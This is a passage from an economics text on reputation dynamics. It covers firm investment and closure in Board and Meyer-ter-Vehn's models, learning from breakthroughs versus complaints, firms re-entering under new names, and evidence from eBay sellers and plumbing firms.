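The difference comes from how many events must happen before the firm closes for investment to keep it open. Suppose that, on average, technology changes once every five years and a good product gets two breakthroughs a year, and that the firm has a month left. If it knows its quality, it needs only a change in technology, because it will see that its new product is good and stay open. The chance of this is about 1.7%. A firm that can't see its quality needs a change in technology and then a breakthrough within the month, and the chance of both is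 about 0.13%. With half a month left, the first chance roughly halves and the second falls to about a quarter. Investment near closure therefore loses its value much faster for the firm that can't see its quality.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest that an academic is often unsure of her own quality, since she knows what she has published but not how good her future work will be. A restaurateur can learn from diners whether the food is good. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite evidence that about a quarter of young restaurants close each year and that their owners work very hard to keep them open. This evidence fits the model of a firm that knows its quality, but it would also fit owners who have borrowed heavily and have no other job to go to.

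Firms with excellent reputations also stop investing, for the same reason as the service provider in Faingold and Sannikov's example. A firm that is unsure of its quality therefore invests little just after a breakthrough, more as its reputation declines, and little again near closure. In the published version of their paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn describe this pattern as a single peak in investment over the time since the last breakthrough.

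### Praise and complaints

The pattern changes if customers learn from failures instead of breakthroughs. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) compares the two kinds of news for a firm that never closes.

With good news, a breakthrough is worth most to a firm with a poor reputation, because such a firm has the furthest to rise. The firm invests until it gets a breakthrough, then stops until its reputation has fallen enough to make investing worthwhile again. Its reputation therefore moves in cycles, and it can always recover.

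Bad news, such as an exploding battery, reveals that a product is bad. A firm with a good reputation invests to prevent such failures because it has the most to lose, while a firm with a poor reputation has little to protect and doesn't invest. If technology changes at least as often as bad products fail, customers' expectations can keep a firm from investing. When they expect it not to invest, its reputation sinks even without a failure, which removes any reason to invest. Two firms that start with nearly equal reputations can therefore end up at opposite extremes.

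Customers' expectations also partly determine where the trap begins. If they expect a firm to invest, its reputation rises and it then has something to protect. The model therefore gives a range of possible starting points for the trap. It leaves out closure, although a trapped firm with bills to pay would be an obvious candidate to close.

The trap depends on complaints being the only news. If a firm that isn't investing can still have a good product from earlier years, and good products sometimes get breakthroughs, a breakthrough can restore the firm's reputation.

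### Leaving and coming back under a new name

Bar-Isaac's seller gets nothing after she quits. But a plumber with a bad record may be able to close one company and open another. Vial and Zurita build this into their model of a competitive industry that anyone can enter. In the steady state, a new name has the lowest reputation of any active firm. A firm whose reputation falls below that level does better with a new name, so firms that have done poorly leave, and some return as apparent newcomers. Customers know this happens, which is one reason they are wary of new names.

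In the model, younger firms, firms with worse reputations and inept firms are all more likely to exit. Young firms are at risk because they start with the lowest reputations, so a single bad result can make their name worth less than a new one. Older firms have usually built up a surplus of good results that protects them.

Changing names protects a seller from the worst effects of bad luck, but it also erases the evidence in the seller's record. The law-of-large-numbers argument applies only when a record keeps growing, and an unlucky good firm that changes its name has to start a new one among many bad firms that have done the same.

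### Evidence from eBay and from plumbers

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used the histories of a panel of eBay sellers to study what happened after negative feedback. A seller's sales grew by an average of 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

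The fall in sales is good evidence that buyers respond to the record. It also leaves a seller with less new information on her record just when she needs it to recover, though new information does not stop at once as it does in the purchase game. Some of the fall may have other causes. A seller who is ill or has lost a supplier could send goods late, sell less and collect complaints even if no buyer looked at the ratings.

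The reason the later complaints arrived faster is less clear. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn offer two explanations for a similar finding in an earlier version of the study. The seller may have stopped trying after the first complaint, as in their bad-news model, or the quality of her goods may have been poor for a while. Buyers may also be more willing to complain about a seller when somebody else already has.

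The bad feedback before exit could come from sellers who stop investing when they expect to close, or from sellers who never change their effort and leave after bad luck. In the earlier example where customers leave as soon as bad reviews outnumber good ones, the last review before they leave is always bad, even if the firm always works hard. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of effort that doesn't depend on feedback. A closed account may also belong to a seller who has opened another.

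How long a good seller must accept low prices depends on how fast buyers learn the seller's type. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2022) fitted a model of buyers' rating decisions to eBay data and used it to simulate sellers' records. In the simulations, a record revealed the seller's type after about 100 transactions, which produced 65 to 70 ratings. A business with a few sales a day would reach that point in weeks, while someone who sells one item a week would need about two years.

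Ryan McDevitt's 2011 study of residential plumbing firms found that firms with worse complaint records were more likely to change their names, as Vial and Zurita's model predicts. This is evidence that firms change their names to escape a bad reputation. However, the same association could arise if owners tend to sell firms that have been doing badly and the buyers rename them.
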